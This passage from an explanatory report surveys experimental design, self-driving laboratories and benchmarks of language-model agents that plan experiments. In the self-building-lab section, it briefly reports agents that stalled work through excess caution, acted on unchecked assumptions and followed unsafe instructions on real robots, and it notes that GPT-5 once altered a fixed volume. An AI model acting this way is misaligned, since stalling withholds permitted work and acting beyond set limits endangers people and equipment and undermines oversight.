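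Zhao and colleagues then trained a policy with a separate input for outside information. The training included both relevant and irrelevant information, and the policy learned to ignore whatever didn't fit the current participant's answers. Its score rose from 13.5 to 13.9 with relevant information and fell only to 13.1 with irrelevant information. A fixed policy can therefore adapt to new information without searching during the experiment, as long as its designers anticipated that kind of information.

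### Retraining halfway through

When designers haven't anticipated a change, they can resume training during the experiment. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) uses a Deep Adaptive Design policy for the first few experiments. It then calculates the posterior from the real results, treats it as the new prior, and trains the policy a little more on simulations of the remaining experiments. The policy no longer has to be ready for every possible history, because part of the history is now known.

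In a search for one hidden source using ten measurements, the original policy gained about 7.0 nats of information. Retraining it after the sixth measurement raised this to about 7.8 and took 5% as many training steps as the original. Retraining worked best just after the midpoint, when there were enough results to learn from and enough experiments left to benefit from it.

The improvement was larger in a simulated study of patience, in which participants answer 20 questions such as whether they prefer a smaller sum today or $100 after some delay. The original policy gained 4.8 nats, and the retrained one gained 6.7.

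Retraining can also correct for a poor initial policy. In a version of the preference study, the original policy gained between 10.2 and 11.5 nats, while a greedy method gained 13.3. The score has many local peaks, and training had probably settled on one of the lower ones. Retraining halfway through raised the gain to at least 13.9. So a policy trained for long-run results can still choose worse than a greedy method if its training fails.

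Hedman and colleagues also tested training priors that were wrong about where the source was likely to be. As the error grew, the original policy's information gain fell almost to zero, while the retrained policy still gained some information. But retraining uses the same model of how measurements depend on the source, so it doesn't directly address errors in that model.

### Searching again when the constraints change

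A new constraint can make a good policy unsuitable even if the model is correct. In the earlier problem of finding out whether two samples differ, the best policy is to identify one sample and then the other. Suppose the laboratory has enough reagent for only one identification. If the laboratory just blocks the second, the policy still identifies the first sample, which reveals nothing about whether the two differ. It then has to use the unreliable comparison, and gains 0.12 bits in total. A planner that accounted for the shortage would run the comparison twice and gain 0.22 bits.

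Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, address this problem by combining trained networks with a search carried out between experiments. Their method, COPEx, builds a tree by proposing a next design, simulating one or more outcomes, proposing a further design after each, and continuing for a set number of experiments. It adjusts all the designs in the tree together to gain as much information as possible within the constraints. The laboratory runs only the first experiment, and COPEx builds a new tree using the real result.

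The trained networks make this search fast enough to be practical. One network approximates the posterior at each point in the tree, and a policy trained without the constraints suggests initial designs. In a test where a sensor could move only a short distance between measurements, one search that started from the policy's suggestions found better designs than ten that started at random, and took less time.

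Guo and colleagues also applied COPEx to the preference study. They set a budget for the total change between successive pairs of baskets over the whole study, because large changes can confuse participants. The table shows the information gained before the budget ran out.

| Method | Budget of 100 (nats) | Budget of 150 (nats) | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy (ALINE) | 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.07 |
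| Trained policy (RL-BOED) | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.002 |
| COPEx, next experiment only | 5.3 | 6.1 | 10 |
| COPEx, next two experiments | 7.0 | 7.5 | 19 |
| COPEx, next four experiments | 6.4 | 6.9 | 29 |

Both policies were trained to maximise information over a whole campaign, but without this budget. They did no better than a version of COPEx that looked only one experiment ahead. COPEx did clearly better when it looked two experiments ahead, because it could then weigh the information from a large change against the budget that change would use up. Researchers could train a new policy for this budget, but they would have to repeat the computationally intensive training whenever the constraints changed.

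Looking four experiments ahead gave lower average scores than looking two ahead, although the margins of error overlap. Guo and colleagues suggest that small errors in the approximate posterior build up as the tree gets deeper.

The benefit of looking ahead also depended on how soon the budget would affect the choice of measurements. In tests where the program had to learn the shape of an unknown function, looking ahead helped when the budget allowed about ten measurements, but with about twenty, choosing one at a time did just as well because the budget affected only the last few choices.

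## How self-driving laboratories choose and run experiments

Most comparisons between planners and greedy methods use simulations, where results arrive instantly and nothing breaks. In a self-driving laboratory, choosing the experiment is only one step. Someone must also set the objective, software must turn the design into movements of pipettes and plates, and the laboratory must check that its instruments measured the right thing.

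### One cycle in a yeast laboratory

Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe a full cycle at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, an older robot for drug discovery, and used it to study baker's yeast. The researchers set the scope, which was mainly how extra nutrients affect the growth of yeast under chemical stress. The cycle then ran as follows:

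1. A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for recurring logical patterns. A statistical model linked the patterns to measured levels of amino acids, producing 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast with less arginine resists caffeine better, which suggests that adding arginine would make caffeine more harmful.
2. For each amino acid, the program picked the hypothesis with the largest weight in the statistical model. It also picked a control, a second nutrient that the model did not link to the effect.
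3. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrote several plans that respected the laboratory's limits. A second language-model agent chose the best one, and a person checked that it was safe.
4. A third agent converted the plan into a structured file. Software compared the file with the original hypothesis and had the agent rewrite it, up to three times, if it failed a check. Other programs then assigned a mixture to each well of a plastic plate and wrote the instructions for the pipetting robot.
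5. The robots filled the plate and grew the yeast for 20 hours while an instrument tracked how cloudy each well became. They then extracted the contents of the cells for a mass spectrometer, which measured the amino acids and other small molecules inside.
6. Software discarded wells with abnormal growth curves and samples that were too small, then tested whether the nutrient had changed the effect of the chemical. About a third of the 976 samples that went through the mass spectrometer were reference samples, for detecting errors in the instrument.

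In the caffeine experiment, caffeine alone reduced growth by 53%. Each unit of arginine reduced growth by a further 19% beyond the separate effects of the two substances. The control nutrient had a smaller effect.

Brunnsåker and colleagues report nine hypotheses. Resistance changed as predicted for three of them, changed in the opposite direction for three, and showed no clear change for the other three. Each prediction also assumed that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells, but both the build-up and the effect on growth matched the prediction only in the caffeine experiment.

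The result of testing glutamate on yeast exposed to formic acid led the system to look for other molecules whose levels tracked growth. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, and the test showed that aminoadipate partly protected the yeast. For another hypothesis, the system found the relevant measurements in its database, so the laboratory did not need to run an experiment.

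This is sequential design, but with little planning. The weight in step 2 reflects how strongly earlier data support a link, not how much a new test would teach. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that a larger version would need to choose hypotheses by how much information each run would provide.

People still prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates by hand, and carried files between machines that were not on the same network. When Chalmers announced the work in September 2026, senior author Ross King said that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

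### Choosing experiments and scheduling robots

A self-driving laboratory chooses which experiment to run and, separately, decides when each machine should do its part. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) assign the scheduling to orchestration software, which runs tasks in parallel, shortens the paths of robot arms and keeps instruments from sitting idle.

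Separate programs can choose the experiments and schedule the equipment. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review, describes a 2021 project in which a company's control system remotely operated a robot in a government laboratory. One program scheduled the equipment while a Bayesian optimiser picked the conditions for an enzyme test. The project tested only 7% of the possible combinations. The optimiser accounts for that saving, because a better schedule would only have finished the same experiments sooner.

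Scheduling may involve looking many steps ahead, for example to make sure that an incubator is free when a plate arrives. A laboratory can therefore do a lot of planning that is unrelated to what its experiments are meant to find out. Other laboratories use a program with a sophisticated policy for choosing experiments but need little scheduling, because a single machine runs the experiments in order.

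The schedule can still affect which experiments a laboratory chooses. If a plate holds 96 samples, running one sample at a time wastes most of the machine's capacity, so laboratories choose in batches. In the drug searches by Jiang and colleagues, the greedy method found 23% fewer hits when it chose batches of 100 than when it chose one sample at a time, but it needed only a hundredth as many rounds, a trade that a laboratory short of time would accept.

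### Three ways to choose a yeast experiment

More than twenty years earlier, *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) had tested the value of choosing experiments well. The robot's task was to work out which genes produce which enzymes in one part of yeast metabolism. Scientists already knew the answers, so they could score the robot's conclusions.

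The robot had eight strains of yeast, each missing one gene and unable to grow without added nutrients. In each experiment, it gave a strain one or two nutrients and checked whether the strain grew. If a nutrient restored growth, the missing gene probably helped make that nutrient or one of its precursors.

According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, nine nutrients could be tested singly or in pairs, which gave 45 possible experiments for each strain and 360 in all. Running every one would have taken more than 180 days. The researchers instead allowed five rounds, which took ten days.

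The robot tried to minimise the expected cost of finding the right theory. Lecture slides by Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, give the ideal rule, here in simplified notation:

EC(H) = min_t [ C_t + p_t EC(H₊) + (1 − p_t) EC(H₋) ]

EC(H) is the lowest expected cost when H is the set of theories still possible. C_t is the cost of test t, p_t is the probability that the yeast grows, and H₊ and H₋ are the theories that would remain if it does and if it doesn't. This is a Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. The recursion continues until only one theory is left, which generally makes the equation too slow to solve exactly.

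King and colleagues approximated each future cost as the average price of the remaining tests multiplied by roughly the number of yes-or-no results needed to single out one theory. That number is close to the entropy of the remaining theories.

Suppose there are four equally likely theories and the other tests cost £50 on average. A £30 test that splits the theories two against two leaves about one more test, so its expected total is £30 + £50 = £80. A £10 test that would give the same result under all four theories leaves about two more tests, so its expected total is £10 + £100 = £110. The robot would run the £30 test, while a rule that always picks the cheapest test would waste £10.

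King and colleagues found that using the robot's rule cost about a third as much in total as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

The nutrients' prices probably explain much of the saving over random choice. The most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, and it appeared in nine of the 45 combinations, so a random choice would use it about a fifth of the time. Avoiding it would save a lot of money without any reasoning about theories. The threefold saving over the cheapest-first rule is better evidence for the value of that reasoning.

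In a trial with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, the robot and the best human did not differ significantly in the number of rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy, according to the original report, which Craven quotes.

### Adam and Eve

The 2004 robot was only partly automated. Its successor, Adam, repeated the same experiments with slightly better results, according to Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material*, and then worked on questions that scientists had not settled.

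Biologists had not identified the genes for some known yeast enzymes. Adam looked up genes for the same enzymes in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. It treated each close match as a hypothesis that the yeast gene encoded the enzyme. Adam then compared the growth of normal yeast with that of yeast lacking the gene, with and without a nutrient related to the enzyme.

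*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People verified three of the conclusions with manual experiments and found evidence for six more in the literature.

One conclusion was probably wrong. Adam predicted that a certain gene produces an enzyme called glutaminase, and all 11 nutrients Adam tested affected growth as expected. But biologists already had good evidence that the gene helps control other enzymes, which could explain the same results. Adam's model of yeast did not include this kind of control. As in the example of the unlisted theory E, more experiments of the same kind increased the robot's confidence without exposing the mistake.

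Adam tested all 20 hypotheses, so the order of its experiments had little effect on its discoveries. They depended more on how it generated the hypotheses and on its capacity to start up to 1,000 experiments a day. Many of the differences in growth were small, so Adam needed 24 repeats of each combination to detect them, which would have been impractical by hand.

Eve was built to find drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe three stages. Eve first tests a random part of a chemical library and then repeats the tests on any hits. In the third stage, it fits a surrogate model to the confirmed hits and uses it to choose further compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity or high uncertainty. It selects each batch of 64 greedily because finding the best possible batch would take too much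 computation.

Williams and colleagues calculated that choosing compounds this way is more economical than testing a whole library. But Eve's best-known discovery came from the first two stages. The researchers screened a library of about 1,600 approved drugs against enzymes from several parasites, and found that TNP-470, which others had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite. The parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the drug as the human version.

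Researchers designed the screening test, and Eve ran it on one compound after another. The researchers replaced a yeast gene with the parasite's version in some strains and with the human version in another, then grew the strains together. A promising drug slows the growth of the strains with the parasite gene but not the strain with the human gene.

### The mobile chemist and the A-Lab

In 2020, Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool had a mobile robot search for better catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. The robot drove between stations for weighing, mixing, illuminating and measuring samples. Lee and colleagues note that this type of layout makes it easy to add instruments but requires precise robots and more complex software.

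An optimiser chose mixtures in batches by adjusting ten variables. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. A random search of 688 mixtures would also have improved on the starting point, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the optimiser contributed and how much the robot did.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes solid materials by mixing and heating powders. It identifies the products with X-ray diffraction, since the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged. In 2023, Gerbrand Ceder's team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Models trained on published papers proposed the first recipes, which produced 35 of the 41. An algorithm that learned from failed attempts found recipes for the other six.

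Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Many of the predicted compounds had different metals in fixed, alternating positions. The critics argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the metals were probably mixed at random across those positions, so the products would be already known compounds. The two arrangements can give similar X-ray patterns, and the critics found the automated analysis too unreliable to tell them apart.

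Ceder's team acknowledged that a person could have analysed the X-ray patterns more carefully, but said its aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that *Nature* later published a correction.

The dispute concerns two possible errors. The A-Lab may have misidentified a known compound as new, or it may have made something other than its target. The second error is more serious for a self-driving laboratory because the algorithm uses each result to choose the next recipe. If it records a failure as a success, it stops trying to make that target and bases later choices on false information about which recipes work.

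### How much faster is an algorithm?

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* reviews attempts to measure the value of choosing experiments by algorithm. It uses two ratios, each of which compares the algorithm's campaign with a reference campaign:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs ÷ experiments the algorithm needs

enhancement factor = algorithm's best result ÷ reference's best result

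The acceleration factor compares how many experiments each campaign takes to reach the same target. The enhancement factor compares their best results after the same number of experiments. Suppose an algorithm finds a recipe with a yield of 80 after 20 experiments, and random choice needs 120 experiments to match it. The acceleration factor is then 6. If the best yield from random choice after 20 experiments is 50, the enhancement factor at that point is 1.6.

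When recipes are chosen at random, the typical best result y after n experiments satisfies F(y)ⁿ = ½, where F(y) is the fraction of all recipes that do no better than y. Twenty random experiments therefore typically reach the top 3.4% of recipes, and 120 reach the top 0.6%. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 reaches the top 0.6% in 20 experiments.

The median acceleration factor in the review is 6, but the values vary widely. The table shows some examples, all compared with random choice.

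| Search | Source of the results | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Battery electrolytes | Computer models | 3 |
| Gold and silver nanoparticles | Simulation | 8 |
| Catalysts for reducing nitrogen | Computer models | 15 |
| Catalysts for producing oxygen | Recorded measurements | Up to 20 |
| Palladium films | Model fitted to measurements | 100 |

The factor tends to be larger when there are more settings to adjust, because random choice is less likely to find good settings in a larger space. It also depends on how hard the target is. Random choice reaches an easy target quickly, so the algorithm can't do much better.

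Enhancement factors vary by more than a hundredfold, largely because the materials differ. If the best possible recipe yields 90 and the median recipe yields 45, no algorithm can have an enhancement factor above 2 relative to random choice. If the median recipe yields 1, the limit is 90. A high enhancement factor may therefore reflect how rare good recipes are more than how good the algorithm is.

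None of the searches in the table compared two campaigns of new physical experiments. Such comparisons are the most informative, according to the review, but they require a laboratory to use time and materials on a method it expects to do worse. In one such comparison, researchers tested 85 ways of processing a solar-cell material, and Bayesian optimisation found four times as many good films as a plan that spread the tests evenly. Of the 111 studies found in the review's search for self-driving laboratories, only 40% measured performance directly.

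The choice of reference can greatly change the result. Random choice is the most common reference because it is simple and its progress is predictable, but few chemists choose experiments at random. The 2004 yeast robot looked far better against random choice than against the cheapest-first rule or the best human. When experts competed against an optimiser with one temperature to adjust, the acceleration factor was only 1.3 or 1.4.

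### What still breaks

The A-Lab stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. According to Sisson, the system then sends an email and a chat message to a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Some machines were not designed for robots to use, and early on the team had to attach a fake finger to one so that the robots could start it.

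Faults are harder to notice when they don't stop the laboratory. In 2010, Sparkes and colleagues warned that people were better than robots at spotting a plate that was defective or badly positioned in an instrument. If nobody notices the problem, the instrument still returns a number, and the algorithm treats it as a measurement of the recipe.

Slow changes are also hard to detect. Chen and colleagues list instruments that drift, chemicals that age and differences between batches of ingredients. If a sensor gradually starts to read low, recipes tested later will look worse than earlier ones, and an optimiser that assumes a stable instrument will move back towards the earlier recipes. Repeating a reference sample, as the Chalmers laboratory did, can reveal the drift, but it uses machine time that could go to new experiments.

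Failed experiments can also provide useful information. If a mixture sets solid and blocks a tube, for example, similar mixtures may do the same. Chen and colleagues recommend that algorithms learn which recipes are likely to fail and avoid them. The algorithm also has to decide whether to repeat a failed experiment, which depends on whether the recipe or the machine caused the failure.

### Laboratories that build what they lack

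An ordinary self-driving laboratory can run only the procedures that engineers have prepared for it. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do this preparation. A researcher gives the agents a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to its machines. The agents work out what the laboratory can't yet do and build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory to practise in. They then write the missing software and, with a person's approval, try it on the real robots.

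In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light shines on them. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, then guided a robot arm through 19 stages to seal a 96-well plate and load it into an instrument. The instrument kept the plate at 60 °C and measured it for eight hours. The brightest wells were among those with the highest pH.

The experiment tested a fixed grid of 48 combinations of three settings, so no result affected the choice of a later recipe. The system had to plan how to run the experiment, but choosing which recipes to test was much simpler.

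On another project, the agent needed to hold small bottles in place on a device that stirs and illuminates them. It designed a holder to fit an empty slot, 3D-printed it and installed it with a robot arm. This is close to open-ended means–end reasoning, the strongest sense of planning, because the agent found and carried out a step that nobody had listed. People still chose the goals and could stop the robots at any time.

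Bai and colleagues found that having a language-model agent reason through every movement was too slow for chemistry. Once the agent found a reliable way to do a task, it saved the procedure as an ordinary program that runs without the language model. If conditions move outside the program's limits, the agent takes over again. As with a trained design policy, most of the computation happens beforehand.

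The agents needed help when they could not observe what was happening. Some machines failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not tell whether a step had worked. Cameras were not accurate enough for inserting parts into tight spaces, so this required force sensors. On a flow-chemistry system, a person had to help determine how deep a needle should go because the camera images did not show it.

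The agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, and at other times were so cautious that work stopped. Disagreements between agents could continue without resolution until a person intervened. Bai and colleagues also cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions on real robots, so their system enforces limits on speed and force separately from the model.

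The system can reduce the need for engineers only if what it builds works again in later experiments. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether new tasks require less engineering and human help as the system is used repeatedly.

### Planning and throughput

Lee and colleagues divide a laboratory's progress into the number of experiments per unit of time, the information from each experiment, and how efficiently the laboratory turns data into knowledge. Robots mainly increase the number of experiments per unit of time, while a good choice of experiment increases the information from each one. Acceleration factors count experiments instead of days, so they leave out how fast the laboratory runs them.

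Throughput alone can produce useful results. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* describes a search for molecules that could be used in lasers. Researchers designed 252 candidates and used calculations to select 51 for testing. Robots then made and measured about 15 a day, with no algorithm using the results of one batch to choose the next. Two of the molecules emitted promising near-infrared light. The robots finished in a few days, while people might have needed several days or weeks for each molecule.

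Sisson reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Choosing experiments by algorithm has a median acceleration factor of 6, usually relative to random choice, and the advantage over an expert is often smaller. These figures come from different laboratories and measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that where robots can run many experiments cheaply, most of the gain in speed comes from the robots.

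The choice of algorithm matters more, relative to the speed of the robots, when each experiment is slow or expensive. If a test takes a week in an instrument that the laboratory can't duplicate, faster robots barely help, while an algorithm that needs a sixth as many tests could save months.

Looking several experiments ahead accounts for only part of the benefit of choosing experiments well. The usual Bayesian optimiser looks one experiment ahead, so most of its advantage over random choice comes from learning from results and scoring the options for the next experiment well. In the searches by Jiang and colleagues, planning further ahead added only a few per cent more hits, except in large batches. Those searches used recorded data, and laboratories have seldom made this comparison with new experiments.

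Chen and colleagues expect planning to matter more when a single experiment consists of several dependent steps, such as mixing, heating and curing a polymer. An early decision can rule out a good result, and the laboratory may not be able to reverse that decision. The A-Lab and the mobile chemist mostly treated each recipe as a separate trial. Among the laboratories that chose experiments by algorithm, the 2004 yeast robot came closest to planning a whole campaign, because its score included an estimate of the cost of all later tests.

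## Language-model agents as planners of experiments

In most of these laboratories, an algorithm ranked experiments that people had listed in advance. A language model can replace the acquisition function and work without a list. It reads the goal and the results so far, then proposes the next experiment.

A language model can help when an optimiser's list of variables leaves something out. Suppose a chemist's yields keep falling, and the optimiser can adjust only the temperature and the amount of catalyst. A language model might suggest that the solvent has absorbed water, which adds a new hypothesis and a new variable. It might also suggest measuring the water content before running any more reactions, which is a subgoal. Adding hypotheses, variables and subgoals in this way is open-ended means–end reasoning, the strongest sense of planning.

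A language model has the earlier results only as text, with no explicit posterior, and nothing forces the beliefs expressed in its output to be consistent.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that a language model's probabilities can depend on the order of the questions. In a made-up case, a model might give a 20% chance that a solvent is wet, and a 90% chance that a test would be positive if it is. The chance of a wet solvent and a positive test is then 18%. If the chemist asks about the test first, the same model might give a 40% chance of a positive result, and an 80% chance that the solvent is wet if the result is positive. The chance of both is then 32%. The two figures should be equal, and any estimate of how much the chemist would learn from the test depends on which one the program uses.

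Choudhury and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often suggested hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out, and that it became confident too soon. Both problems got worse as the history grew longer.

### Combining a language model with Bayesian design

Their method, BED-LLM, uses the language model to generate hypotheses and predictions, while an ordinary program keeps track of the evidence and chooses the next question. In the game 20 Questions, where the player has to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

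1. The language model suggests a varied batch of possible answers, such as the names of celebrities.
2. For each name, the model estimates how probable the replies so far would be. The program discards any name that makes one of the replies too improbable, and gives the remaining names equal probability.
3. The model suggests several questions.
4. The model estimates the chance of a "yes" to each question for each name. The program uses these estimates to calculate every question's expected information gain (EIG), then asks the question with the highest.
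5. The program adds the reply to the history, keeps the names that still fit and returns to step 1.

Equal probabilities give a crude posterior. However, BED-LLM can add a hypothesis at any point if the language model generates it, unlike the program that could never include the unlisted theory E.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on three sets of 100 targets. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the model for a good question. The table shows the success rates for GPT-4o.

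| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the next question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons first, then writes the question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without discarding inconsistent hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

GPT-4o could write good questions but was much worse than the calculation at choosing between them. But the calculation needed reliable beliefs to be useful. When the program kept hypotheses that contradicted earlier replies, it did worse than GPT-4o alone on animals and things.

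BED-LLM chooses its questions greedily, one at a time without planning later ones. It also improved film recommendations, where people's answers are less predictable than in 20 Questions. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may track evidence better and gain less from the method.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making a protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let a language model design real experiments on a much larger scale. They wanted to reduce the cost per gram of one fluorescent protein made by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of molecules extracted from cells instead of living cells.

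Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of experiments. In each round, GPT-5 designed a batch of plates, with 78 recipes on each plate and four copies of each recipe. Ginkgo's robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next batch. GPT-5 had no results to work from in the first round, which used 146 plates.

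The six rounds covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The whole project tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates in six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

A litre of the new mixture costs about 23% less than the earlier one and produces 27% more protein. Cell extract and DNA account for more than 90% of the earlier mixture's cost, and the new mixture uses less of both. But the robots put the same amounts of extract and DNA into every standard reaction, and GPT-5's task was to get more protein out of those amounts by changing the other, cheaper ingredients. It therefore didn't find this saving by varying the extract and DNA.

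GPT-5 also suggested ingredients that weren't on its list, which a program like Minerva can't do. It proposed more than 20, and Ginkgo's staff bought those they could find. Several ended up in the best recipes. GPT-5 identified the building blocks for RNA as expensive and suggested cheaper precursors. It made this suggestion before it had access to the paper describing the previous record, which had used some of the same substitutes.

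Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis software and the paper on the previous record, and Ginkgo's staff supplied better DNA and cell extract. Because these changes coincided, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better choices of experiment. The results also don't show whether GPT-5 chose recipes better than a Bayesian optimiser would have with the same plates.

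The team varied how it selected from GPT-5's designs. In the first three rounds, another language model scored them in the role of a senior scientist. In the next two, the team picked at random from the designs that passed the software checks. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scores. Using the second model's scores as an acquisition function therefore had no clear benefit.

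The software checks confirmed that the robots could carry out each design, covering the plate layout, controls, number of replicates and permitted volumes. Many designs failed these checks, so the team asked for twice as many as it needed. Only two of the 480 plates had serious flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit-conversion error left only two sugars in every well.

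People wrote all the robots' procedures, prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. They also changed some of the stock solutions after GPT-5 noted inconsistent results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the work covered only one protein and one type of cell extract. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, they detected nine, only six of which were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

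### Discovering laws that nobody has written about

GPT-5 could draw on decades of published biochemistry. Researchers have tested how well language models experiment without that help by putting them in simulated worlds with invented laws.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on worlds of moving particles, where the model has to work out the forces between the particles. It chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. After a limited number of rounds, it submits an explanation and a program that predicts how new particles will move. To pass, the model needs a program error below 10% and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1 against a rubric written by experts.

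Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models on 22 worlds, with five attempts at each. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt, on average | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The best model passed half the worlds only when it had five attempts at each. The hardest worlds had hidden features, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions.

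The researchers also gave the models results from randomly placed particles, to measure how much the choice of experiments mattered. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the positions themselves. The open-weight models did about equally well either way, so they made little use of the chance to choose.

The two best models also used extra rounds differently. GPT-5.5 was ahead with only two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after four. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a type of law early and then only adjusted the numbers. Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds. When the models failed, it was mainly because they experimented too little. In one case, a model missed a force that changed over time because it hadn't measured at enough different times.

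*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a different kind of world. A model studies a crystal with properties such as temperature and conductivity, some of which affect others. It can change one property at a time and observe the effect on the rest. It then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same laws, and state which properties affect which.

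A model can predict correctly without identifying the causes. When GPT-5.2 only read earlier measurements of crystals with six variables, it predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its map of causes scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means no missing or invented links. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, while the map's score rose to 0.80.

The models typically used about half of the experiments they were allowed, whether they succeeded or failed. According to the project's website, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, the final theory matched the model's own data 90.8% of the time in successful runs and 45.6% of the time in failed ones. Many models therefore submitted theories that their own data contradicted.

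Asking the model to check its theory against the data before submitting raised accuracy from 48% to 60% on problems with four variables. The main tests had at most 50 problems of each size, so the gain may be only about six more correct answers, and the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

Better experiments made a bigger difference. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of an ideal series of experiments, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, though its map of causes got slightly worse. The model could evidently make good predictions from good data but was poor at collecting that data.

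### Letting the agent build its own optimiser

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, a system they built at the British research funding agency ARIA. Albert divides the work between several agents running on the same language model. One proposes competing hypotheses and experiments, a second chooses which to test or decides to stop, and a third runs the experiment. Albert worked in five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules, for up to 24 hours.

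The results varied widely between subjects. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the rules in a cause-and-effect world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of ecology, physics and genetics. These figures are generous because they come from the best of three runs, with no penalty for false rules.

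Rowstron and Chadha also gave Albert a problem better suited to Bayesian optimisation. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients to make the best possible alloy, using noisy measurements. The first 15 experiments carried no penalty, and each one after that lowered the score. In some versions, Albert could write and run its own programs, so the language model could build an optimiser instead of choosing each experiment itself.

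Gemini 3.1 often wrote surrogate models and ran large searches on them. It made the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments per run, and its programs often exceeded the limits on time or memory. GPT-5.4 wrote small programs to test variations on its best alloy so far. Its alloys were not as good, but it needed only about 35 experiments. Being able to write programs improved the final score surprisingly little. An agent that writes its own optimiser still has to judge how much searching the budget justifies, and the models differed greatly in this.

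### Comparing models with expert researchers

The invented worlds have fixed pass marks, so they don't show how the models compare with people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes that comparison on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model.

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well a model chooses experiments, not how well it writes code. The model therefore describes each experiment in words, and an assistant model, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same assistant, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

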